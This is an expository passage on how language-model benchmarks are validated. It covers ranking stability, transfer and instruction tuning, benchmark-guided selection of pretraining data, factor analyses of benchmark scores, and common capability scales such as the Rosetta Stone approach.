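Instability correlated at 0.96 with disagreement between tasks. The instability measurements are worst cases, in which random labels could replace nearly all of a task's real ones. But even when each task kept at least half of its real labels, 13 percent of the model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard swapped order.

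Unless every task ranks the models in the same order, the overall winner depends on how much weight each task gets, such as how much science questions count compared with commonsense ones. Without a theory of general language competence, the choice of weights is largely arbitrary. A ranking on one task, such as translation, doesn't have this problem, but a test of general competence needs diverse tasks, so the problem limits Hardt's defence there.

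### What a ranking can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that benchmark results support a scientific conclusion only together with further assumptions. They divide the reasoning into steps, three of which apply to SQuAD as follows:

| Step | Conclusion about a system | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | It would do as well on new questions of the same kind. | The test questions are independent of the system, randomly sampled and numerous. |
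| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other question-answering benchmarks. | Performance is similar across datasets, and the score is informative about other scoring rules. |
| Conceptualization | It is good at question answering. | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data cover its range, and the score reflects success. |

Miller and colleagues' results support the first conclusion. They contradict the second for scores but largely support it for rankings. The third doesn't follow in either case, because SQuAD doesn't test whether a system can find the right passage. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a similar view of ImageNet. They don't think its scores show how accurately models classify images in general, but they consider its rankings good enough for tracking engineering progress.

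Researchers can often find the better method without a theory of the capability being tested. But to conclude that the winning model has more of a particular linguistic ability, they need a theory that explains that ability and relates it to others, and test items that represent what the theory links to the ability. This is close to what Schlangen asked for, so his criticism is compatible with Hardt's defence.

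### Engineering and understanding

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, observe that researchers don't collect datasets to test a specific scientific hypothesis. Engineers can therefore use the results to choose a method, but rarely to explain why it works. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind likewise says AI advanced mostly by trial and error aimed at better performance, without the scientific foundations of a mature discipline.

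Engineering advances clearly accumulated. Researchers first tested the transformer on translation, then used it for BERT and GPT-3. Knowledge about language accumulated less directly. Researchers can't tell from a gain of two BLEU points whether a system got better at word order, pronouns or rare vocabulary, and engineers don't need to know this to build the next system.

Pierce expected engineering to follow science. Liberman suggested in 2010 that the order might be reversed, with language technology serving as a new scientific instrument, as the microscope and telescope did in the 17th century. For example, Hanna and colleagues could investigate in their circuit study whether grammar and reasoning use separate mechanisms in a language model only because engineers had already built models that do both.

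## Does training on one language task help with others?

Researchers can test Schlangen's transferability condition by training a model on one task and checking whether it then does better on another. Two large experiments of this kind appeared in 2020, when researchers still fine-tuned a pretrained model separately for each task.

### Training on one dataset and then another

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, started from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They fine-tuned it on one of eleven datasets and then fine-tuned it again on one of ten target tasks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa on each target task without the first step, which gave an average score of 78.2. The table shows how seven of the first datasets changed that average:

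| First dataset | What the model has to do | Training examples | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | Answer questions about causes and effects in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a story | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer questions that need everyday knowledge | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | +0.7 |
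| Quora Question Pairs | Decide whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | Answer questions about feelings and social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG | Give each word a grammatical tag | 38,015 | −9.9 |

Training on another task first raised the target score in only 43 of the 110 combinations. The largest gain was 10.1 points, when the model trained on Cosmos QA before MultiRC, a set of questions that require information from several sentences of a paragraph. The largest loss was 31 points, when it trained on Quora Question Pairs before CommitmentBank, a small inference dataset.

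Some of the losses came from training runs that failed and left the model no better than chance. These failures were more common after training on Quora Question Pairs and SocialIQA. Each figure is an average of three runs, so one failure can lower it a lot. So the worst results may be due to unstable training as much as to any conflict between the tasks.

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, were more optimistic. They used BERT and 33 datasets of three kinds: classifying texts, answering questions and labelling the words of a sentence. They measured the relative gain from training on another dataset first:

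g = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

Here p₁ is the target score without the extra step and p₂ is the score with it, so a rise from 50 to 60 is a gain of 20 percent. With full training data for both tasks, training first on the best dataset of the same kind as the target raised the target score by an average of 5.4 percent. With only 1,000 training examples for the target, the average gain was 47 percent. Transfer therefore mainly made up for missing data on the target task.

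These averages include only the best of about ten candidate first datasets for each target. They show what a researcher could gain by always picking the best one, which is partly why they look so much better than the averages from the RoBERTa experiment.

### Task descriptions were a poor guide

If transfer depends on shared capabilities, a good description of two tasks should be enough to predict whether training on one will help with the other. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that training first on tasks involving inference and common sense tended to help. But SocialIQA seems to fit that description as well as Cosmos QA does, and training on it first lowered the score on all ten target tasks. Dataset size didn't predict transfer any better. Quora Question Pairs has 14 times as many examples as Cosmos QA but was no more helpful.

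To find out which skills carried over, Pruksachatkun and colleagues also tested the models on 25 narrow tasks, such as identifying the tense of a verb or what a pronoun refers to. Models that were good at working out references tended to have higher target scores, but the overall pattern was too diffuse to show which skills had transferred. Some of the strongest correlations were with tasks that resemble RoBERTa's pretraining, such as detecting swapped neighbouring words. The harmful datasets apparently made the model forget some of what it had learned in pretraining, so a good first dataset may be good partly because it causes little forgetting.

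Vu and colleagues also found that training a model to label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech could greatly improve its results on DROP, a set of questions that often require arithmetic. This surprising gain came when there was little DROP data to train on. Dataset size, similar source texts and similar tasks all mattered in some settings, but none predicted transfer in every setting.

Their best predictions came from measurements of trained models. They fine-tuned BERT on a task and calculated how strongly each of its parameters, θ, affected the probability of the correct answers:

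F = (1/n) Σᵢ [∂ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / ∂θ]²

The sum runs over the n training examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ. A large F means that a small change to the parameter has a large effect on this task. The F values for all the parameters form a profile of the task, and tasks with similar profiles depend on similar parts of the model.

For each target, Vu and colleagues ranked the 32 other datasets by how similar their profiles were to the target's. In the setting with 1,000 target examples, the dataset that helped most came fourth on average when the target was a question-answering task, and about eighth when it was a classification task. In a random order, its average rank would be between 16th and 17th. A simpler profile, based only on how pretrained BERT represents a dataset's texts, did almost as well for question-answering and classification targets. So transfer isn't arbitrary,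 but both methods predicted it from the datasets themselves, not from descriptions of the tasks. This is a problem for the capability argument, which relies on such descriptions.

### Turning old datasets into instructions

In 2021, researchers began to train models on many datasets pooled together and reworded as instructions, a method called instruction tuning. An SNLI pair, for example, becomes a prompt containing both sentences, the question of whether the second follows from the first, and the possible answers. A model trained on dozens of datasets at once has to use the instruction to identify the task, whereas a model trained on a single dataset doesn't need the instruction because the task is always the same.

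In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten prompts for each of 62 existing datasets, including SNLI. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. The team then used the prompts to fine-tune a Google model with 137 billion parameters and named the result FLAN.

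"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether training carried over to new kinds of task. It sorted the datasets into 12 clusters and, for each cluster it tested, trained a separate model without that cluster's datasets. For the natural language inference test, it also left out the paraphrase datasets, which pose a similar problem. The paper's model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had any examples in its prompt.

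Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, left four kinds of task out of training at once: inference, resolving references, completing sentences and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of eleven datasets from those groups. It also clearly outscored the model it was based on.

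Training on old task datasets therefore helped with kinds of task that those datasets didn't include, which is much stronger evidence of transfer than the mixed results for pairs of tasks. But FLAN outscored its original model on only three of seven commonsense and reference tasks that already took the form of finishing a text, and instruction tuning made Google's models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks. Sanh and colleagues improved a model with only 3 billion, though, perhaps because it was pretrained differently or their prompts were more varied.

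### How much more tasks helped

The collections grew quickly. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions* with the help of 88 contributors. For their English experiments, they trained on 757 tasks and tested on 119 others, after removing any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) combined earlier collections into one with 1,836 tasks in *The Flan Collection*.

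All four projects tested whether more training tasks led to better results on unseen ones:

| Study | Training material | Results on unseen tasks | Did gains level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 to 7 clusters | Average rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis | Not by 7 clusters |
| Sanh and colleagues | 39, 49 and 55 datasets | Median rose at both steps on all 5 test datasets | Not by 55 datasets |
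| Wang and colleagues | Up to 757 tasks | Rose by a similar amount with each doubling | Not by 757 tasks |
| Longpre and colleagues | 8 to about 1,800 tasks | Rose by a similar amount with each doubling | Only for the smallest of 5 models |

Gains did level off in two other ways. Wang and colleagues found that using more than 64 examples per task brought no further improvement on unseen tasks. Longpre and colleagues found that scores on tasks in the training mixture peaked at around 200 tasks, then declined slightly as the model had to divide its training among more tasks.

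A steady gain per doubling means that each additional task contributes less than the one before. If N is the number of training tasks, the score is roughly

score = a + b log₂ N

where b is the gain from a doubling. Going from 757 tasks to 758 adds about 0.002b, or one five-hundredth of what another 757 tasks would add. On this estimate, the collection as a whole was valuable, but a single new-task paper added almost nothing to it. The formula treats tasks as interchangeable, though, and a task unlike all the others might add a good deal more.

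How much training on other tasks helps depends on which tasks are used. When Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 35.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The same model scored 41.4 percent when trained instead on the much smaller 2021 FLAN collection, and 50.3 percent when trained on the full 2022 mixture. They warned that going beyond 1,800 tasks might not help without attention to the tasks' variety and quality.

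The method also worked at the largest scale of the time. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), training on 1,800 tasks improved PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, by an average of 9.4 percent.

### What replaced the task collections

Longpre and colleagues expected instructions generated by language models and human judgments of a model's answers to supplement the older task collections. Instead, these newer kinds of data have largely replaced those collections. Developers now usually fine-tune a pretrained model on conversations and worked solutions, many of them written by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored by a person, a program or another model, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

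*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) compared old and new fine-tuning data under equal conditions. The team trained more than 1,000 models from twelve pretrained models with around 7 billion parameters each. Alpaca and UltraChat, two collections of instructions and conversations written largely by OpenAI's models, generally improved results across a range of benchmarks. The older FLAN data made most results worse. One of the few exceptions was Natural Questions, which was also in the FLAN training data.

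The comparison is somewhat unfair to FLAN. The main experiment used 1,000 examples from each of three groups of FLAN datasets, which is too narrow a sample to show the effect of pooling dozens of tasks. FLAN's answers also tend to be very short, which probably lowers a model's scores on benchmarks that reward full, helpful replies. But newer pretrained models are much better than those of 2021, and they may gain little from training on brief answers to old quiz questions.

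### Using benchmarks to choose pretraining text

Benchmark data can also influence a model without being part of its training. Developers discard most of the web text they collect before pretraining, and they need some way to decide what to keep. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that keeps the documents most similar to benchmark questions:

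1. Convert the benchmarks' training questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their content.
2. Score each document by how highly it ranks in similarity to at least one question.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and use it to filter the whole collection.

The researchers applied this to ten standard benchmarks and, separately, to 39 others. They removed documents that overlapped with the ten benchmarks' test questions. For each selection, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

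| Basis for keeping documents | Average on the 10 benchmarks | Average on the 39 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the 10 benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| An existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the existing filter, selecting text for the ten standard benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1 points. Anyone who looked only at the ten would have concluded that the model was better overall. Selecting text for the 39 did about as well as the existing filter on both sets, including the one it targeted.

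Smaller training runs that each targeted one benchmark show which abilities improved together. A model trained on text resembling WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, scored 75.7 on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage. This matched the result of selecting text for LAMBADA itself. But the same model scored 27.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25 percent, while selecting text for MMLU gave 53.0 percent. Selecting text for one benchmark of school and exam knowledge also improved results on others of that kind. As the researchers targeted more of the 39 benchmarks, results on the ten untargeted ones stayed flat until about five were targeted, then improved steadily.

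The existing quality filter also depended on benchmarks. Its developers tried different examples of "good" text and kept the ones that led to better benchmark results. Pretrained models learn mostly from ordinary text, but developers have used benchmarks to help choose that text. New-task papers contribute to pretraining in this way, though their contribution depends on which benchmarks developers choose to use.

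### Tasks as places to practise

In reinforcement learning, a task with an automatic scoring rule can also serve as an environment, where a model acts, sees what happens and receives a score. Developers can build environments from software bugs, mathematics problems and simulated websites. An environment only needs a way to check whether the model succeeded, not the correct answers that datasets of the 2010s supplied for models to imitate.

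*Playpen* (2025) turns dialogue games, in which players pursue a goal mainly by talking, into environments of this kind. It includes 15 games from clembench, a benchmark developed by Schlangen's group. In Taboo, one player has to describe a word without using it or certain related words, so that another player can guess it. Other games test whether players can keep track of what their partner knows or find their way around a map. A model can learn from recorded games or from games it plays during training. The software can also replay a game from the same point several times to compare how different moves turn out.

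Such games take little work to extend. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* that nobody has to write reference answers, because the rules determine whether the players succeed. Each clembench game also comes with a program that creates new rounds, although some games need manual work, such as finding related words for Taboo.

*Playpen* assumes that feedback from a game is most useful when the model can already play it to some extent. A model that loses every game gets the same score for everything it tries, so the scores don't help it find better moves. Reinforcement learning therefore relies heavily on what the model learned before. It can still lead to new abilities, because a model that wins one game in fifty can learn from that win and then master situations it couldn't reach before.

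Whether practice in many environments makes a model more generally competent depends on how far the improvement spreads. A model that trains on Taboo might improve only on new Taboo words, or also on games it has never played, or even in ordinary conversation. The first result would be comparable to a good score on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI. The others would be evidence of broader transfer. Researchers could look for it with the method of Wei and colleagues, by leaving out whole families of environments, training on the rest and testing on those left out.

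### Did the datasets teach skills or bring them out?

The success of instruction tuning has two possible explanations. The model may have learned general skills from the datasets, such as drawing inferences, that it could then use on other tasks. Or it may already have learned these skills by predicting text, and learned from the datasets only how to recognise an instruction and answer in the expected form.

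Sanh and colleagues noted at the outset that a model may practise some tasks during pretraining. Many websites consist of trivia questions followed by their answers, so a model that learns to predict such pages is practising question answering. The researchers checked that the test data for their held-out tasks hadn't leaked into the pretraining text, but that text could still contain similar material.

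Several results favour this second reading:

- **Few examples were enough.** Sixty-four examples per task are enough to show what kind of answer someone wants, but hardly enough to teach inference from scratch. Before its training, the largest English model that Wang and colleagues used scored 30.2 on the unseen tasks, barely above the 28.5 for copying an answer from the prompt. Afterwards it scored 62.0.
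- **Wording mattered a great deal.** T0's score on HellaSwag rose from 33.7 to 57.9 percent when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt and let the model simply continue the text. The ability was there all along. T0 also scored only 32.3 on the test tasks of Wang and colleagues, who suspected that their style of instruction was too different from the one T0 had learned.
- **Reversed tasks helped.** Longpre and colleagues included versions of old tasks that gave the answer and asked for the question. Without these, the MMLU score of their 3-billion-parameter model fell from 50.3 to 41.7 percent, although the reversed tasks contain the same information as the originals.
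- **Familiar text worked best.** Harada and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped most when the pretrained model already found the training text easy to predict. Fine-tuning on English data also improved results on exams in Chinese and Japanese, and it can't have taught the models those languages.

The evidence for the first reading comes mostly from experiments in which every model also trained on the target task. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned both an instruction-tuned model and its original version on individual tasks. The instruction-tuned model learned faster and ended with higher scores, including on tasks outside its earlier training. Both models could learn the answer format from the target task's examples, so something more than the format seems to have carried over. The gains that Pruksachatkun and colleagues found on MultiRC also suggest this. But in the experiments of Vu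 and colleagues, most of the advantage disappeared when the target task had plenty of training data, so the earlier training may often have provided a head start rather than a lasting skill.

Instruction tuning probably worked mainly by bringing out abilities from pretraining, but also taught some skills. The steady gains up to 1,800 tasks could have come from either effect, because a larger collection contains both more skills and more ways of phrasing a request.

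A controlled comparison could show whether training on many tasks teaches a model skills or only brings out abilities it already has. Researchers would train one copy of a pretrained model on a large pool of tasks and a second copy on the same number of prompts in the same formats. The second copy's prompts would contain only questions that the original model already answers correctly when given a good prompt with examples, so this copy would learn how to respond without having to learn much else. Researchers would then fine-tune both copies on an unfamiliar task with increasing amounts of data. If the datasets only brought out existing abilities, the two copies should do equally well throughout. If the datasets taught skills, the first copy should start ahead and keep at least part of its lead.

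A second version of the experiment would instead remove quiz pages, worked exercises and similar material from the pretraining text, then train the pretrained model on the pool of tasks. If the model learns the skills from the pool itself, this training should still help with unfamiliar tasks. Most of the benefit should disappear if it depends on what the model would have picked up from the removed pages.

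## Do scores on different benchmarks reflect one general ability?

Transfer experiments look for shared capabilities by changing a model's training. Researchers can also look for them by comparing the scores of many finished models across benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. If one general ability explained this pattern, the theory Schlangen demands of how competence divides into capabilities would be much less necessary, because almost any sound task would measure progress toward that ability.

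### How one number can summarise a table

Suppose five models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Pronouns | Inference | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 50 |

A single number per model, f, is enough to describe the first four. If f is 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D, three formulas reproduce all twelve of their scores:

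pronouns = 40 + 10f

inference = 30 + 15f

arithmetic = 10 + 20f

Here f is a hidden factor, one that nobody measured directly but that accounts for the scores. The multipliers 10, 15 and 20 are the tests' loadings, which show how strongly each test is linked to the factor. Model E doesn't fit, because its scores on pronouns and inference imply that f is 4, which predicts 90 for arithmetic, but it scored only 50. Describing E's scores requires a second factor that affects only arithmetic.

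Real scores never fit this neatly. Factor analysis estimates the loadings and factor values that best reproduce the correlations between benchmarks, and attributes the rest of each score to something specific to that benchmark, such as an oddly worded prompt. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, then further combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It does not separate out the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark. In both methods, a factor or component that accounts for most of the variation and has positive loadings on nearly every test is a candidate for a general ability. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman described a general factor of this kind behind people's scores on different mental tests.

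### How many factors did researchers find?

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises several attempts to find such factors in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

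These counts depend partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors. A strict rule keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than a factor would in a table of random numbers of the same size. Looser rules keep more factors, so a study that finds eight doesn't necessarily contradict one that finds three.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components to summarise each model's scores in a few numbers, then used those numbers to predict its performance on other tasks, including tasks that models carry out as agents. They were less concerned with naming abilities, and such a summary can be useful for prediction even if its components don't correspond to separate abilities.

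### Is the general factor only model size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. He used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between the task groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could predict.

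In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation that the task groups shared. Model size, which was not an input to the analysis, accounted for 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor.

Kearns proposed an alternative, the structured capabilities model, which makes two changes. It treats size as something that influences each capability:

capability = w log n + ε

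Here n is the number of parameters, w is how strongly size affects that capability, and ε is whatever else makes a model better or worse than expected for its size. The other change makes scores rise with capability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since no score can exceed 100 percent.

Three factors then replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Kearns interprets the largest as covering simple tasks such as counting objects, the next logical deduction and sarcasm, and the smallest tasks with many steps. He concludes that the general factor was an illusion.

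His own results give reason to doubt this. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same split of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve, not the information about size, broke up the dominant factor. The three new factors are also related to size about as strongly as the old one was. They start to rise at successively larger sizes, so they may partly separate easy tasks from hard ones rather than different kinds of ability.

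Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one task group at a time. The average squared error was 1.16 with his model, 1.47 with the principal components of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 with size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

His warning about size still matters. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all increase with age, so a factor analysis would find a strong common factor. That factor would not be evidence that vocabulary has anything to do with running. Scores from models that range from tiny to very large could produce a common factor in the same way.

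### Training on the test task

Differences in how models are trained also affect their rankings, as Hardt noted in his defence of benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call it "training on the test task" when a model is trained on material that resembles a benchmark, such as thousands of other multiple-choice science questions.

Such training can be legitimate and may benefit users. But it makes scores hard to compare, because developers choose different training data and often keep it secret. It can also make rankings differ between benchmarks. If one model was trained on multiple-choice questions and another on writing out solutions, each may score higher on the benchmark that matches its training.

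Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this on 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of every model on the same training examples, making 1,464 fine-tuned models in all, then tested each copy on separate test questions. They call a model's score after fine-tuning its potential, as distinct from its performance without preparation.

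### How much the rankings came to agree

The researchers measured ranking agreement with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of models and count the pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). Without ties, tau is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2.

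Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after the fine-tuning, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means that, on average, two benchmarks put about 76 percent of the 1,830 pairs of the 61 models in the same order before the fine-tuning and about 88 percent afterwards.

The benchmarks fell into categories according to their descriptions, and the averages within and between categories are more informative than the overall figure:

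| Benchmarks compared | Tau without preparation | Tau after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding with each other | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Language understanding with question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Language understanding with medicine | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics with language understanding | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The language understanding category included MultiNLI, Quora Question Pairs and other tasks from GLUE. After models received equal preparation, their rankings on these benchmarks agreed with their rankings on question-answering benchmarks as closely as with one another. Anyone choosing a model can therefore use one benchmark as a fair guide to the others. But this agreement counts against discriminant validity, because the rankings give no sign that "language understanding" is a separate ability. Mathematics remained somewhat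 more distinct, though that category contained only two benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the scores. The first component's share of the variation rose from 70 to 86 percent, and from 74 to 93 percent among models in the Qwen family. Much of what had looked like a variety of strengths apparently came from differences in preparation.

### What the shared potential might be

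Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, offers one clue. Zhang and colleagues measured it on encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and online questions and answers from 2025, all published after the models were released. For models that had only been pretrained, perplexity before fine-tuning was a good predictor of their rankings on benchmarks such as pronoun puzzles after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78.

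So the shared factor may largely be how much a model learned from pretraining, which also fits its correlation with the amount of computation used. For models that had already been through instruction tuning, tau was only 0.51. Newer models also learn much of how to solve science problems and write code from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this later stage doesn't affect pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity. Text prediction alone therefore can't reliably rank the leading models of 2026.

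The experiment also has limits that probably increase the agreement between benchmarks. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, and most reasonable tests would rank the smallest and largest in the same order. The researchers also excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. Equal preparation may have been least effective on these benchmarks.

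More fundamentally, fine-tuning on a benchmark's own examples uses the same benchmark to train and test a model, which Schlangen criticised. Potential in this sense includes the ability to learn a dataset's shortcuts, and models may rank similarly across 24 datasets partly because some learn shortcuts better than others.

### Preparing models without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a version of the method that needs only one example with a correct answer, plus the test questions without their answers. It has two steps, both of which use reinforcement learning:

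1. The model practises on the single example, which teaches it the expected form of the answer.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The program treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the responses that gave it.

The majority can be wrong, but a model that mostly reasons correctly will usually receive a useful signal. The step gives the model no outside knowledge, so it mainly makes the model more consistent at producing answers it could already reach.

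The method raised the correlation between model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. GSM8K requires a written answer, while MathQA is multiple choice. Wang and Heckel also checked whether training on the test questions had distorted the scores. They split another benchmark in half, trained the models on one half, and found that results on the other half were nearly the same.

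The study also tested models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a reported score of 0.6 percent on the MATH-500 problems, while a version fine-tuned for mathematics had scored 50.0 percent. After both went through the two steps, they scored 40.5 and 46.3 percent. Most of the original 49-point gap therefore seems to have come from unfamiliarity with the task, not from an inability to do the mathematics. This fits the view that fine-tuning often brings out what a model has already learned. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, which stayed ahead after the others went through the two steps.

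The single example can be essential. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, a model that skipped the first step learned to answer "appendicitis" almost every time. That answer always won the majority vote, so the program kept rewarding it. The method is also unsuitable for writing code, because correct programs can look quite different, so a vote can't easily identify them.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

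Even if two benchmarks rank models alike, it isn't clear whether 80 percent on one is a greater achievement than 60 percent on the other. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled this by placing models and benchmarks on a common scale. Their formula gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100 percent when capability is much higher than difficulty and 0 when it is much lower.

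The researchers estimated all three quantities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the benchmarks they were tested on. For example, if one model scores 95 percent on an old benchmark and 30 percent on a new one, the new benchmark must be harder for that model.

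The data can't determine where the scale should start, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of a unit is arbitrary for a similar reason. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the collection of pronoun puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1. The table applies the formula to three of their capability estimates, and adds an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4:

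| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 | 80% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

For GPT-5 on the invented benchmark, α(C − D) is 4 × (2.65 − 2.5), or 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. The capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units, which produces a difference of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 62 on the harder invented benchmark. A score of 60 percent on the invented benchmark corresponds to a capability of 2.60, so it requires much more capability than a score of 80 percent on WinoGrande.

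The formula can predict scores that are too low for weak models. WinoGrande, for example, offers two answers to each question, so a model that guesses at random should score 50 percent. The formula treats this score as a capability of 0 and predicts lower scores for weaker models, although they would also get about 50 percent by guessing. Kearns avoided this problem by using a version of the curve that never falls below the score expected from guessing.

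### How well a single scale works

The scale describes the existing scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The capability estimates also predicted a separate measure, the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. The estimates accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62 percent for individual benchmarks. But both quantities have risen steadily over time, so some of this agreement would appear even if they measured different abilities.

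The formula allows each model only one capability, and some models clearly don't fit. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of nearly the same data, in which a second component captured this contrast. Burnham named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A single number doesn't show such differences, much as one value of f didn't show model E's trouble with arithmetic.

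The choice of benchmarks also affects the scale. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. They think their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. A model's capability score therefore reflects its overall standing on the benchmarks that researchers happened to build and use.

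Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version with better-justified uncertainty estimates. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* extends the approach by adding human results, because it is hard to know what a capability score of, say, 2.54 means in practice. Human results make the scale easier to interpret, but they don't show that it measures a single ability.

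### One ability or several?

Zhu tested whether one number is enough to summarize a recent model's benchmark scores. The data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including professional assignments and customer service at a bank. The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

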